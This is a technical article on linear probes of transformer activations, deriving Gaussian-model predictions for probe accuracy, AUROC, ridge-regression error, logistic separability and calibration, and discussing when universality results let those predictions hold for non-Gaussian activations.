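# When Gaussian models predict how linear probes behave in transformers

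## Linear probes and the Gaussian models used to predict them

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its next word. The model stays fixed while the probe learns to predict a property from those activations, such as whether a statement is true or whether a reply is a lie. Researchers use probes to find out what a model represents and to detect behavior such as deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which compares methods for detecting deception, uses two linear probes as its baselines.

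Statisticians have exact formulas for the error of such probes when the activations are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a multivariate bell curve, which a mean and a covariance describe completely. Real activations are not Gaussian. A few coordinates are far larger than the rest, and extreme values occur more often than they would under a Gaussian distribution. Some of the formulas still hold for real activations and others fail badly, and it takes work to find out which.

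### From text to activation

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as an embedding, a fixed list of numbers for the token. Each layer then adds to it twice. An attention sublayer adds information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network adds the result of a computation on that position's own vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) is the standard reference for this description. A probe receives the running total at a chosen layer. This activation is a vector h with d coordinates.

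The residual stream is a sum of terms, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that each later sublayer's output is a nonlinear function of the earlier ones. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear tool will work, and only experiments can show whether one does. The sum may not be Gaussian either. Sums of many independent terms tend towards a Gaussian, but this one has a few dozen or so terms, and they depend on one another.

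A probe takes a single vector, but a text has many tokens, so the experimenter has to choose one token or combine several. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gave Llama 2-7B-Chat a two-choice question with the answer "A" or "B" already filled in, and stored the residual stream at that letter after layer 13 of 32. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the punctuation mark that ends a statement, after finding that the model's true-or-false output changed when they swapped activations around that point. When they used the last word instead, the main directions of variation sometimes reflected the word itself, with a cluster for statements ending in "China" whether true or not. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, averaged over all the tokens of a response.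 The choice affects how well a Gaussian model fits, since activations that cluster by country are much further from Gaussian than averages over many tokens are likely to be.

### Four ways to fit a probe

Every linear probe has a direction w, a vector with one weight per coordinate of the activation h. The probe scores each example by the inner product w·h and classifies it as positive if the score exceeds a threshold. The common methods differ only in how they find w.

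Two of them need only the class means and the covariance. The covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of two coordinates' deviations from their means, which is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. The within-class version measures deviations from the mean of each example's own class.

- The difference-of-means probe uses w = μ₊ − μ₋, the average positive activation minus the average negative one.
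- The Fisher probe, or linear discriminant analysis, corrects this for the covariance: w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).
- Logistic regression models the probability of the positive class as 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) and picks the w and b that make the observed labels most probable.
- Ridge regression minimises the average squared error (y − w·h − b)² plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. It suits numerical targets: *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses it to predict places and dates from activations, choosing λ by cross-validation. With labels coded +1 and −1 it also serves as a classifier.

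An example with two coordinates shows how the difference-of-means and Fisher directions differ. Suppose the positive and negative classes are equally common and have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 3, and their covariance is 3. The second coordinate alone carries no information about the class, but it shares most of its noise with the first, so subtracting it from the first cancels noise. The difference-of-means direction, (2, 0), ignores the second coordinate, while the Fisher direction, (2, −2), subtracts it. An activation at (2, 2) therefore scores 4 on the difference-of-means probe, which classifies it as positive, and 0 on the Fisher probe, which puts it on the decision boundary.

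Two numbers measure how well a score separates the classes. The signal-to-noise ratio is the gap between the two class means of the score, divided by the within-class standard deviation (computed from the average of the two variances if they differ). The AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If the scores in each class are Gaussian, the signal-to-noise ratio determines the AUROC. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative score is then also Gaussian, with the gap as its mean and twice the within-class variance as its variance, so the AUROC is Φ(ratio/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

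| Probe, given unlimited Gaussian data | Direction (up to scale) | Signal-to-noise ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.76 |
| Fisher | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.92 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 3 | (2, −1) | 1.51 | 0.86 |

The Fisher direction maximizes the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, and Ying and colleagues give the short textbook proof. Logistic regression gives the same direction here because Gaussian classes with a common covariance satisfy the logistic model exactly. Ridge regression returns the Fisher direction when there is no penalty, and turns towards the difference of means as the penalty λ grows.

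The signal-to-noise ratio can be computed from means and covariances alone for any distribution. Converting it to an AUROC uses the Gaussian assumption, and the result can be wrong. Suppose the Fisher score in the example took only two values in each class, one standard deviation above or below the class mean. Then the AUROC would be 0.75 at a ratio just under 2 and 1 at a ratio just over 2, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.92 for both.

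The direction that best separates the classes is not always the one a researcher wants. Marks and Tegmark describe a case much like the example, where a second feature overlaps with truth. Logistic regression tilts away from the overlap, while the difference of means still points along the truth direction. They found that intervening along difference-of-means directions changed the model's outputs more, though the probes' accuracy was about the same. Later comparisons favour the fitted probes on accuracy. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that logistic regression and a linear support vector machine performed best on true and false statements. The difference of means did reasonably well, and a small nonlinear network did worse than the best linear probes. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a logistic probe with a tuned ridge penalty on six models and six datasets. Averaged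 over layers, its accuracy was 7.15 percentage points higher than that of the difference of means. However, the difference-of-means direction changed less when they randomly dropped a fifth of the training data.

### Too few examples for the textbook

With unlimited data, the table above could be filled in for any mean and covariance, leaving little to predict, but probes seldom have that much data. Braun trained on 250 pairs of activations, or 500 vectors with 4,096 coordinates each.

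At that size, two of the four recipes fail. The within-class covariance matrix has over eight million distinct entries, and 500 vectors are too few to determine them. The estimated matrix has no inverse, so the Fisher formula cannot be applied without some correction. Logistic regression fails for a different reason. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) points out that with fewer examples than coordinates, some direction always separates the two classes perfectly. Lengthening a weight vector in that direction always makes the observed labels more probable, so no finite weight vector fits best.

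A linear probe can fit random labels perfectly even when it has more training examples than coordinates. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) starts from a result of Thomas Cover's. If the labels are coin flips independent of the data, a separating direction still exists almost surely in high dimensions whenever d/n exceeds 1/2. A probe with 4,096 coordinates can therefore fit 7,000 random labels without error, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the activations encode anything. Candès and Sur found the boundary for Gaussian data in general. Both real signal and label imbalance make separation easier. If nine labels in ten are positive but otherwise random, the boundary falls to d/n = 0.255, so with 4,096 coordinates, logistic regression needs about 16,000 examples to have a finite maximum likelihood estimate.

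The standard theory is inaccurate even on the safe side of the boundary. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 examples with 800 coordinates, or five examples per coordinate, which is enough by common rules of thumb. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large, which pushed the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. In a second simulation of the same size, the weights had a standard deviation of about 4.75 across samples, while the textbook formula gives 2.66. Tests at the 5 per cent level rejected a true null hypothesis nearly 11 per cent of the time.

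Textbook results hold d fixed and let n grow without limit. In the proportional regime, n and d grow together with their ratio fixed. Real datasets don't grow this way, but the limit is useful because it keeps the estimation noise that vanishes in the textbook limit, and its formulas are already accurate at moderate sizes. In simulations with 4,000 examples, 90% of them labeled positive, Candès and Sur always found a finite solution below d/n = 0.24 and never above 0.28, consistent with the predicted threshold of 0.255. To apply the formulas to Braun's probes, one would set n/d to 500/4,096, or 0.12. The predictions may be less reliable, because the formulas assume independent examples and the two activations in each pair come from the same question.

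Adding a ridge penalty gives logistic regression an estimate throughout this regime, where the unpenalised estimate does not exist. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019) presents this as a main argument for penalties. The penalty also changes which direction the probe finds, so a useful theory has to include it.

### What the Gaussian model supplies

Theorists call a model of the data solvable when the probe's error in the proportional regime follows from a few equations whose inputs are the mean, the covariance, n/d, the penalty and a description of how labels arise. Gao and colleagues, for example, assume Gaussian activations with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and labels that depend, with some randomness, on one true direction. The probe's fitted direction then has a part along the true direction and a part at right angles to it, which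 is noise from the particular training set. As n and d grow, the lengths of these two parts approach fixed values that no longer vary between training sets. These two values and one auxiliary number solve three equations, so the analysis has three unknowns instead of thousands of weights. The fitted direction affects accuracy only through the ratio of the two lengths.

*Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) derives formulas of this kind for any number of Gaussian clusters with general means and covariances, a setting closer to the data probes are used on. Gao and colleagues use their model to explain why accuracy and stability change with the penalty, not to describe real activations.

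To apply such a formula to a real model, one replaces the activations with a Gaussian surrogate, which is hypothetical data with the same mean and covariance. The surrogate can be a single Gaussian matched to all the activations or a mixture with one Gaussian matched to each class. The mixture is more faithful because two well-separated classes produce a distribution with two peaks, while a single Gaussian has only one. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, replacing each component of a mixture with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance leaves the training and test errors unchanged. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) found that whether a single Gaussian is enough depends on how the direction that determines the labels lines up with the means and covariances of the clusters.

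### Three meanings of "universality"

Researchers call it "universality" when such a replacement works, but they use the word for three different claims. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) distinguish these claims in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*.

A Gaussian claim about a probe can concern its error, its scores or its fitted direction. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that a probe trained and tested on the real activations has the same error as one trained and tested on the surrogate. A second claim is that the scores are Gaussian, meaning that the histogram of w·h for one trained probe over fresh examples is a bell curve (within each class, if the surrogate models each class separately). A third is that the fitted direction is Gaussian, meaning that if the probe is retrained on many independent samples, its weight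 vectors scatter around their average like draws from a Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues think this last claim is plausible for smooth losses, because a fitted direction behaves roughly like an average over many examples, but they assume it where needed without proving it.

The three need not hold at the same time. In one of their simulations, the data had 30 independent coordinates, each with a two-humped distribution, and there were 50 training examples. With squared loss and a ridge penalty, the error matched that of the Gaussian surrogate even though the histogram of scores was plainly not Gaussian. When they mixed some absolute-value loss into the squared loss and left the data unchanged, the surrogate no longer predicted the error. Whether activations are Gaussian enough therefore depends on the probe and the quantity being predicted.

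People who build probes want to predict the accuracy from 500 labelled examples, the gain from labelling 500 more, the AUROC on a new dataset, and the false-alarm rate at a given threshold. They need to know which of these predictions they can rely on when the activations are visibly not Gaussian. An error formula for ridge regression may need only the first kind of universality. The formula Φ(ratio/√2) for the AUROC assumes that the scores are Gaussian, which is weaker than assuming that the activations are, and Ying and colleagues found most of the scores they examined close to Gaussian within each class. A false-alarm rate of one in ten thousand depends on the far tail of the score distribution, and a histogram that looks like a bell curve is weak evidence about that tail.

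## Calculating what a Gaussian model predicts for a probe

The simplest Gaussian model of a probing dataset has two equally common classes with means m and −m. Each activation is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. The length |m| measures how strongly the activations represent the property. The best possible probe, which has weight vector m and no bias, would have accuracy Φ(|m|), or 0.98 when |m| = 2.

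### The accuracy of a difference-of-means probe

Suppose a researcher has n labelled examples, half from each class, and fits a difference-of-means probe with its threshold at zero. The researcher can predict the probe's accuracy on new examples in four steps.

1. Give each example a label y of +1 or −1. Half the difference between the class averages equals the average of y·h over all n examples, and halving w changes no classification. Each y·h is m plus standard Gaussian noise, so w = m + z/√n, where z holds d independent standard normal numbers.
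2. A new positive example is h = m + ε. Its score w·h is Gaussian with mean w·m and variance |w|², so the probe classifies it correctly with probability Φ(w·m/|w|). By symmetry the same holds for negative examples.
3. The numerator is w·m = |m|² + m·z/√n. The second term has standard deviation |m|/√n, which is 0.09 for |m| = 2 and n = 512, against a first term of 4. It hardly matters.
4. The squared length is |w|² = |m|² + 2m·z/√n + |z|²/n. The middle term is again small, but |z|² is a sum of d squared standard normals and so is close to d. The last term therefore comes to about d/n.

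The accuracy is then Φ(|m|²/√(|m|² + d/n)). Each weight's error has a variance of only 1/n, but together the d errors add d/n to the score's variance without adding any signal.

With |m| = 2 and d = 4,096, the formula gives a predicted accuracy of 0.88 at n = 512, 0.96 at n = 4,096 and 0.98 with unlimited data. The formula can also help decide whether to label more examples. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples raises the predicted accuracy from 0.87 to 0.92, and reaching 0.95 takes about 2,140. Estimation noise dominates when n is below d/|m|², so a property represented half as strongly needs four times as many examples to pass that threshold. Compressing activations before probing can lower the threshold if it reduces d and preserves m.

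Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, derived this kind of formula for any number of classes. They also proved that no method outperforms class averaging in the limit when the classes are balanced, the noise is equal in all directions and the class means are themselves random Gaussian vectors. But in their simulations with nine classes of unequal frequency, least squares and logistic-type fitting outperformed averaging once there were enough examples.

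Noise in real activations is far from equal in all directions. If both classes have covariance Σ, the same four steps give

accuracy = Φ(|m|² / √(mᵀΣm + tr(Σ²)/n)),

where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of Σ (the variances along its principal directions). The squaring gives high-variance directions great influence. Take the example with n = 512 and raise the variance of one uninformative coordinate from 1 to 100. The predicted accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.76. This prediction is also less dependable, because a single large term doesn't average out as 4,096 small ones do. If the probe's weight on that coordinate happens to be near zero, the accuracy is still 0.88, and if the weight is two standard deviations from zero, it is 0.66.

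### AUROC and the best direction

For a probe direction w, the signal-to-noise ratio is w·δ/√(wᵀΣw), where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the average of the two class covariances. The AUROC formula derived earlier, Φ(ratio/√2), holds whenever the scores along w are Gaussian in each class, even if the classes have different covariances. Accuracy at the midpoint threshold is Φ(ratio/2) if the scores also have the same variance in both classes. The 512-example probe has a ratio of 2.31, so its predicted accuracy is 0.88 and its predicted AUROC is 0.95.

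The direction can also come from a probe trained on a different dataset. Ying and colleagues do this, using the formula together with the Mahalanobis cosine, a covariance-weighted similarity between two probes.

The Fisher direction has the highest ratio, whether or not the activations are Gaussian. Multiplying the activations by Σ^(−1/2) gives the noise variance 1 in every direction. The difference of means becomes q = Σ^(−1/2)δ, and the probe direction becomes u = Σ^(1/2)w. The squared ratio (w·δ)²/(wᵀΣw) then equals (u·q)²/|u|², which is |q|² times the squared cosine of the angle between u and q. It is largest when u points along q, which means w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. The Fisher probe is thus a difference-of-means probe in the rescaled coordinates, and its ratio is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

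This assumes that Σ is known. A researcher who has to estimate Σ from a few thousand examples can end up with a much worse probe than the difference of means. Calculating how much worse requires the theory of ridge regression.

### Ridge regression and the effective number of dimensions

Ridge regression is easiest to analyse with a numerical target. Let the target be y = w₀·h plus noise of variance σ², and let s₁, …, s_d be the eigenvalues of Σ. If the researcher knew Σ, ridge regression with penalty λ would multiply the component of w₀ along direction i by sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ). With n examples it multiplies that component, on average, by sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ), where κ is a larger, effective penalty. A single equation determines it:

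λ/κ = 1 − D₁/n, where D₁ is the sum of sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ) over all d directions.

Since κ appears on both sides, this is a fixed-point equation, which a few lines of code can solve. A direction whose variance is far above κ contributes almost 1 to D₁, and one far below κ contributes almost 0, so D₁ is the effective number of dimensions that the probe fits. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) states the equation for the total squared error instead of the average, so its λ is n times the one here. In *Dimension free ridge regression* (2022), the sums run over infinitely many directions, so they depend only on the eigenvalues and not on the number of coordinates.

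The expected squared error on a new example is

(B + σ²)/(1 − D₂/n).

Here B is the variance of the part of the signal that the penalty removes. It equals the sum of sᵢw₀ᵢ²κ²/(sᵢ + κ)², where w₀ᵢ is the component of w₀ along direction i. D₂ is a second count of effective dimensions, the sum of (sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ))². The denominator accounts for the added error from estimating that many dimensions from n examples.

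When Σ is the identity matrix, the fixed-point equation becomes a quadratic, κ² + (1 − d/n − λ)κ − λ = 0. The error beyond the unavoidable noise is (κ²|w₀|² + σ²d/n)/((1 + κ)² − d/n), as in *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024). With n = d = 4,096, a signal of variance 1, noise of variance 0.25 and λ = 0.25, the quadratic gives κ = 0.64, so the probe fits D₁ = 2,497 effective dimensions of the 4,096. D₂ is 1,522 and B is 0.152, so the expected error is 0.402/0.628 = 0.64, which equals κ only because of the round numbers chosen. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.39, compared with 1 for always predicting the mean.

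The theory also predicts the training error. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) gives equations for any convex loss and a general covariance, which reduce to closed forms for ridge regression. In the notation used here, the training error is the test error times (λ/κ)². In the example it is 0.098, less than a sixth of the test error. Since λ/κ equals 1 − D₁/n, a researcher can also estimate the test error without holding out any data, by dividing the training error by (1 − D₁/n)².

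With unequal variances, the error depends heavily on which directions carry the signal. Suppose 96 directions have variance 10, the other 4,000 have variance 0.01, and there are 512 examples and no penalty. The fixed-point equation gives κ = 0.086 even though λ is zero, because the many weak directions together act as a penalty on the strong ones. The error beyond the noise is 0.09 if a signal of variance 1 lies in the strong directions, but 1.19 if it lies in the weak ones, which is worse than predicting the mean. Since the activations and the number of examples are the same in both cases, predicting a learning curve requires knowing how the target aligns with the covariance as well as the covariance itself.

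### The error peak at n = d

As the penalty λ goes to zero with n above d, κ also goes to zero, and the identity-covariance formula gives an error beyond the noise of σ²(d/n)/(1 − d/n). With d = 4,096 and σ² = 0.25, this error is 0.25 at n = 8,192, and it grows without limit as n falls towards d.

At n = d, exactly one weight vector fits all the training targets. Fitting their noise as well as their signal takes very large weights, because some directions vary very little in the training sample. With fewer examples than coordinates, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the solution approaches the shortest of them as the penalty shrinks to zero. The error then falls again, from 10.4 at n = 4,000 to 0.75 at n = 2,048. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the error falls on both sides of the peak. The best penalty, λ = (d/n)σ²/|w₀|² in this model, removes the peak and gives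 errors of 0.64 at n = 2,048, 0.40 at n = 4,000 and 0.18 at n = 8,192.

Classification has a similar peak. When ridge regression is trained on labels of +1 and −1 from the two-class model with identity noise, its accuracy is

Φ(|m|²/√(|m|² + d/n) × √(1 − D₂/n)).

The first factor is the one for the difference of means, and the second accounts for the error from inverting an estimated covariance. Without a penalty, D₂ is d when n is at least d, and n²/d when n is smaller. At n = d, D₂ equals n, so the second factor is zero and the probe does no better than chance. Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that the same factor, √(1 − d/n), applies to least squares when n is above d and the classes are balanced, with orthogonal means of equal length.

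The table applies this formula to |m| = 2 and d = 4,096. The last column is for unpenalised logistic regression, calculated from the equations below.

| Examples n | Difference of means | Least squares, no penalty | Ridge, λ = 1 | Logistic, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 4,096 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 8,192 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
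| 40,960 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The accuracy of unpenalised least squares reaches 0.89 at about 1,270 examples, then falls to chance as the number of examples grows. Even a small penalty prevents most of this drop. At n = d, the accuracy is 0.78 with a penalty of 0.01 and 0.89 with a penalty of 0.1. *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) analyses ridge, hinge and logistic losses on two Gaussian classes. It also finds a peak in error at low penalties, and shows that in some cases a penalty achieves the lowest possible error.

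In the table a larger penalty is always better, because as λ grows the ridge probe turns into the difference of means, and that is the best probe for identity noise. With correlated noise this is no longer so. For a general covariance Σ shared by the classes, the accuracy is

Φ(mᵀ(Σ + κ)⁻¹m × √(1 − D₂/n) / √(mᵀΣ(Σ + κ)⁻²m + D₂/n)).

It is a special case of the formulas in *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*. A small κ lets the probe cancel correlated noise, as the Fisher probe does, while a large κ keeps D₂ low, so the best penalty balances the two.

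These formulas require the true means and covariance, and using raw estimates instead can give very misleading predictions. In the two-class example with 8,192 examples, the best possible signal-to-noise ratio is 4. Calculating √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) from the training data would give about 6, which suggests an accuracy above 0.99. The fitted Fisher probe has a ratio of 2.67 and an accuracy of 0.91. Ying and colleagues estimated the best ratio from the half of each dataset that they trained on, and got at least 88 for every truthfulness dataset at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. A true ratio of 88 would mean that a probe practically never makes a mistake. The estimates were more likely this high because there were fewer examples than coordinates.

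### When logistic regression separates the training data

Logistic regression has its own critical sample size, the point at which a linear probe can classify every training example correctly. The threshold for coin-flip labels, d/n = 1/2, came up earlier. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, calculated it for classes at m and −m. Separation happens, with near certainty in large dimensions, when d/n exceeds the minimum over t of

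E[min(0, √(1 + t²)·G + t|m|)²],

where G is a standard normal variable and E denotes the average over it. One can read this as follows. Take a direction with length t along m and length 1 at right angles to it. The expression inside the brackets is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary, and otherwise it is the squared distance by which the example falls on the wrong side, up to scale. By adjusting the remaining weights to the training set, the probe can repair an average squared violation of up to d/n. If some t leaves less than that to repair, the data are separable.

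| Length of m | Best possible accuracy | Threshold d/n | Examples needed for a finite fit, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8,192 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.27 | about 15,000 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.048 | about 85,000 |

The better the activations represent a property, the more examples an unpenalised logistic probe needs before it has a finite solution. Few probing datasets are that large. Unequal variances don't change this threshold if the signal-to-noise ratio of the Fisher direction stays the same, because an invertible change of coordinates turns any covariance into the identity and maps separating directions to separating directions. Candès and Sur use this argument in their proof for the logistic model.

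When the data are separable, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples. Deng and colleagues derive the accuracy of this maximum-margin classifier from two equations in two unknowns, which I used for the logistic column of the first table. Logistic regression improves slowly, gaining less than one percentage point between 20,000 and 85,000 examples, and does not collapse at n = d as least squares does. Deng and colleagues did find double descent when they held n fixed and gave the probe more of the coordinates. The error fell, rose towards the separability threshold and fell again beyond it. Their formulas are derived in the limit of infinite size, but this isn't a serious obstacle, because they matched simulations with only 200 training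 examples, averaged over 500 repetitions.

This calculation depends more on the Gaussian assumption than the one for the difference of means did. Deng and colleagues, like Thrampoulidis and colleagues for least squares, use a theorem that replaces the whole n × d matrix of Gaussian noise with two Gaussian vectors, one of length n and one of length d. No such replacement is available for an arbitrary distribution. The threshold also depends on how many examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary and how far they are from it, which a mean and a covariance do not determine.

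### Inflated weights and overconfident probabilities

Even with enough data for a finite solution, the weights of a logistic probe come out too large. Sur and Candès calculated the inflation from three equations. When the true log-odds have variance 5, the weights are too large by a factor of 1.17 with ten examples per coordinate, and by the factor of 1.5 mentioned earlier with five. The true log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is an example's real probability of being positive.

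The weights are noisy as well as inflated. With five examples per coordinate, their equations imply that the fitted log-odds of a new example are 1.5 times the true log-odds plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.1. Examples that the probe assigns a probability of 0.95 are then positive about three quarters of the time, and about 30 per cent of examples with a true probability of 0.5 get a predicted probability above 0.9 or below 0.1. With ten examples per coordinate, only 4 per cent do.

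Beyond the separability threshold, the weights of an unpenalised probe keep growing during training, and every predicted probability goes to 0 or 1. An unpenalised probe trained on 512 examples would therefore misclassify 14 per cent of new examples, with a predicted probability of 0 or 1 for each.

Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant does not change the order of the scores, so inflation by itself does not affect AUROC. A researcher can undo the inflation by dividing the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. A penalty also helps, but the penalty that gives the best classification accuracy may not give accurate probabilities. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) reports a trade-off between accuracy and calibration in a solvable model with Gaussian inputs. Even with a tuned penalty, the calibration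 error (the gap between predicted and true probabilities) rose and fell in a pattern like double descent as the number of parameters increased. Averaging over many plausible weight vectors gave well-calibrated probabilities but more classification errors.

### The predictions

Each prediction below is labeled by what it uses from the activation distribution: the class means only, the means and covariance, or the full distribution.

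1. With unlimited data, the difference-of-means probe points from one class mean to the other, whatever the noise. **Means only.**
2. No direction has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the Fisher direction, whose ratio is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). **Covariance.**
3. A difference-of-means probe trained on n examples has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2|m|²/√(mᵀΣm + tr(Σ²)/n). **Covariance**, provided that no single direction dominates tr(Σ²).
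4. A probe's AUROC is Φ(ratio/√2), and its accuracy at the midpoint threshold is Φ(ratio/2) if the classes have equal score variance. **Full shape**, but only that of the one-dimensional score.
5. The squared error of ridge regression follows from κ, D₂ and the way the target lines up with the covariance. **Covariance.** Yaakoubi and colleagues show that with a linear target this can hold even when the scores are not Gaussian.
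6. With identity covariance, the error of unpenalised least squares peaks at n = d, and a suitable penalty removes the peak. **Covariance.**
7. An unpenalised logistic probe separates its training data once d/n exceeds a threshold, which falls as the signal gets stronger. **Full shape**, except that for balanced coin-flip labels the threshold is 1/2 for a much wider class of distributions.
8. Below that threshold, logistic weights are too large by a calculable factor, and the predicted probabilities are too extreme. **Full shape**, although Sur and Candès found the same factor of 1.5 in a simulation with independent coordinates that took only three values each.

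## Why non-Gaussian activations can give Gaussian results

A linear probe uses an activation h only through its score w·h, a weighted sum of d coordinates. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms is close to Gaussian even if the terms are not. A formula derived for Gaussian activations can therefore be correct for other activations too.

Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. If a probe weights them all equally, the histogram of its scores is nearly a bell curve. If one coordinate instead accounts for four fifths of the score's variance, the histogram has two peaks, however many other coordinates there are.

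Dependence between coordinates can have the same effect even when no weight is large. Suppose every coordinate has variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 1/64, because they all contain a little of one shared quantity. With 4,096 equal weights, that quantity accounts for 98 per cent of the score's variance, so the score is Gaussian only if the quantity is. If the weights add up to about zero, the shared quantity cancels. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which the average weight must be close to zero.

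According to an older result, most randomly chosen directions give nearly Gaussian scores if the length of the activation hardly varies between examples and no small group of directions holds most of the variance. But training chooses a fitted probe's direction to separate the classes, so that direction may be one of the exceptions.

### The condition on the fitted probe

A theorem about fitted probes therefore has to cover every direction that the fit might choose. Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, call a symmetric, convex set S of directions a domain of Gaussianity if

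max over w in S of |E φ(w·h) − E φ(w·g)| → 0 as d grows,

for every bounded function φ with bounded slope. Here g is the Gaussian surrogate for h. The maximum means that even the worst direction in S must give nearly Gaussian scores. For independent coordinates of equal variance, S can hold all vectors of bounded length whose largest weight is below some limit that shrinks to zero as d grows. If the coordinates are independent only after multiplication by Σ^(−1/2), the limit applies to the entries of Σ^(1/2)w.

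In their main theorem, Saeed and Montanari prove that the minimum training loss, including the penalty, converges to the same value for the real activations and the surrogate if S contains every direction the fit can choose and the direction that determines the labels. They also assume independent examples, a ratio n/d between fixed bounds, and scores with bounded variance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. They call the condition on S essentially necessary, and they construct two problems in which the best direction lies outside S and the surrogate gives the wrong loss.

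### Replacing the examples one at a time

The proof in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (Hu and Lu, 2020) shows most clearly why the condition is enough. It replaces the n real examples one by one with examples from the Gaussian surrogate. The total training loss is of order n, so the totals for the real and Gaussian data agree to leading order if each of the n replacements changes the expected total by an amount that tends to zero.

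1. Remove the example and fit the probe to the other n − 1. Call the resulting direction w₋.
2. Add an example with label y, whose score under the old probe is s = w₋·h. Refitting moves this score to some new value z. That lowers the loss ℓ(z, y) on the new example but raises the loss on the others by about (z − s)²/(2γ). The minimum total loss therefore rises by about min over z of ℓ(z, y) + (z − s)²/(2γ).
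3. The number γ measures how easily the probe can change the example's score without spoiling its fit to the others. It combines contributions from many coordinates, so it is nearly the same for a real example and a Gaussian one.
4. The fit of w₋ did not use the new example, so the two are independent and the central limit theorem applies to s. Real and Gaussian examples therefore raise the loss by nearly the same amount on average.

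Hu and Lu bound the difference in step 4 by 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. After n replacements, the average loss per example has changed by at most about 1/√d, which vanishes as d grows. The bound in step 4 increases with the largest weight in w₋, so the proof must also show that no weight becomes large, which is one of its harder parts.

Step 2 also explains why the scores of training examples are usually not Gaussian, even when the activations are. Refitting moves each score from s to z. In ridge regression, the score moves a fraction D₁/n of the way to the target (61 per cent in the earlier example with n = d = 4,096). In logistic regression, the size of the move depends on the score, which distorts the bell curve. Hu and Lu plotted the training scores of logistic probes with 1,800 examples and 900 features, and the histograms became less Gaussian as the penalty shrank. Held-out examples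 are therefore better for checking whether scores are Gaussian.

The argument so far covers the training loss, but users of probes care about the test error. Hu and Lu extend the argument to the test error by adding a small multiple τ of the score variance, wᵀΣw, to the training loss. The derivative of the minimum loss with respect to τ, taken at τ = 0, is the score variance of the fitted probe. Since the minimum is the same for real and surrogate data at every small τ, the derivatives also agree. A second added term gives the probe's alignment with the true direction in the same way, and these two numbers determine the test error. This step requires the limiting minimum to be differentiable at τ = 0, which one can check in the Gaussian model.

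Saeed and Montanari change all the examples at once. For activations with mean zero, they replace each h with sin(t)h + cos(t)g and decrease t from π/2 to 0, which keeps the covariance constant. Their version allows non-convex losses, for which replacing one example might move the best probe far while barely changing the minimum. Their result for the test error needs a further condition, which holds, for example, for a convex loss with a ridge penalty if the errors converge in the Gaussian model. With Ruan and Sohn, they later used these results to prove universality for maximum-margin classifiers, to which unpenalised logistic regression converges on separable data.

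### Activations for which researchers have proved it

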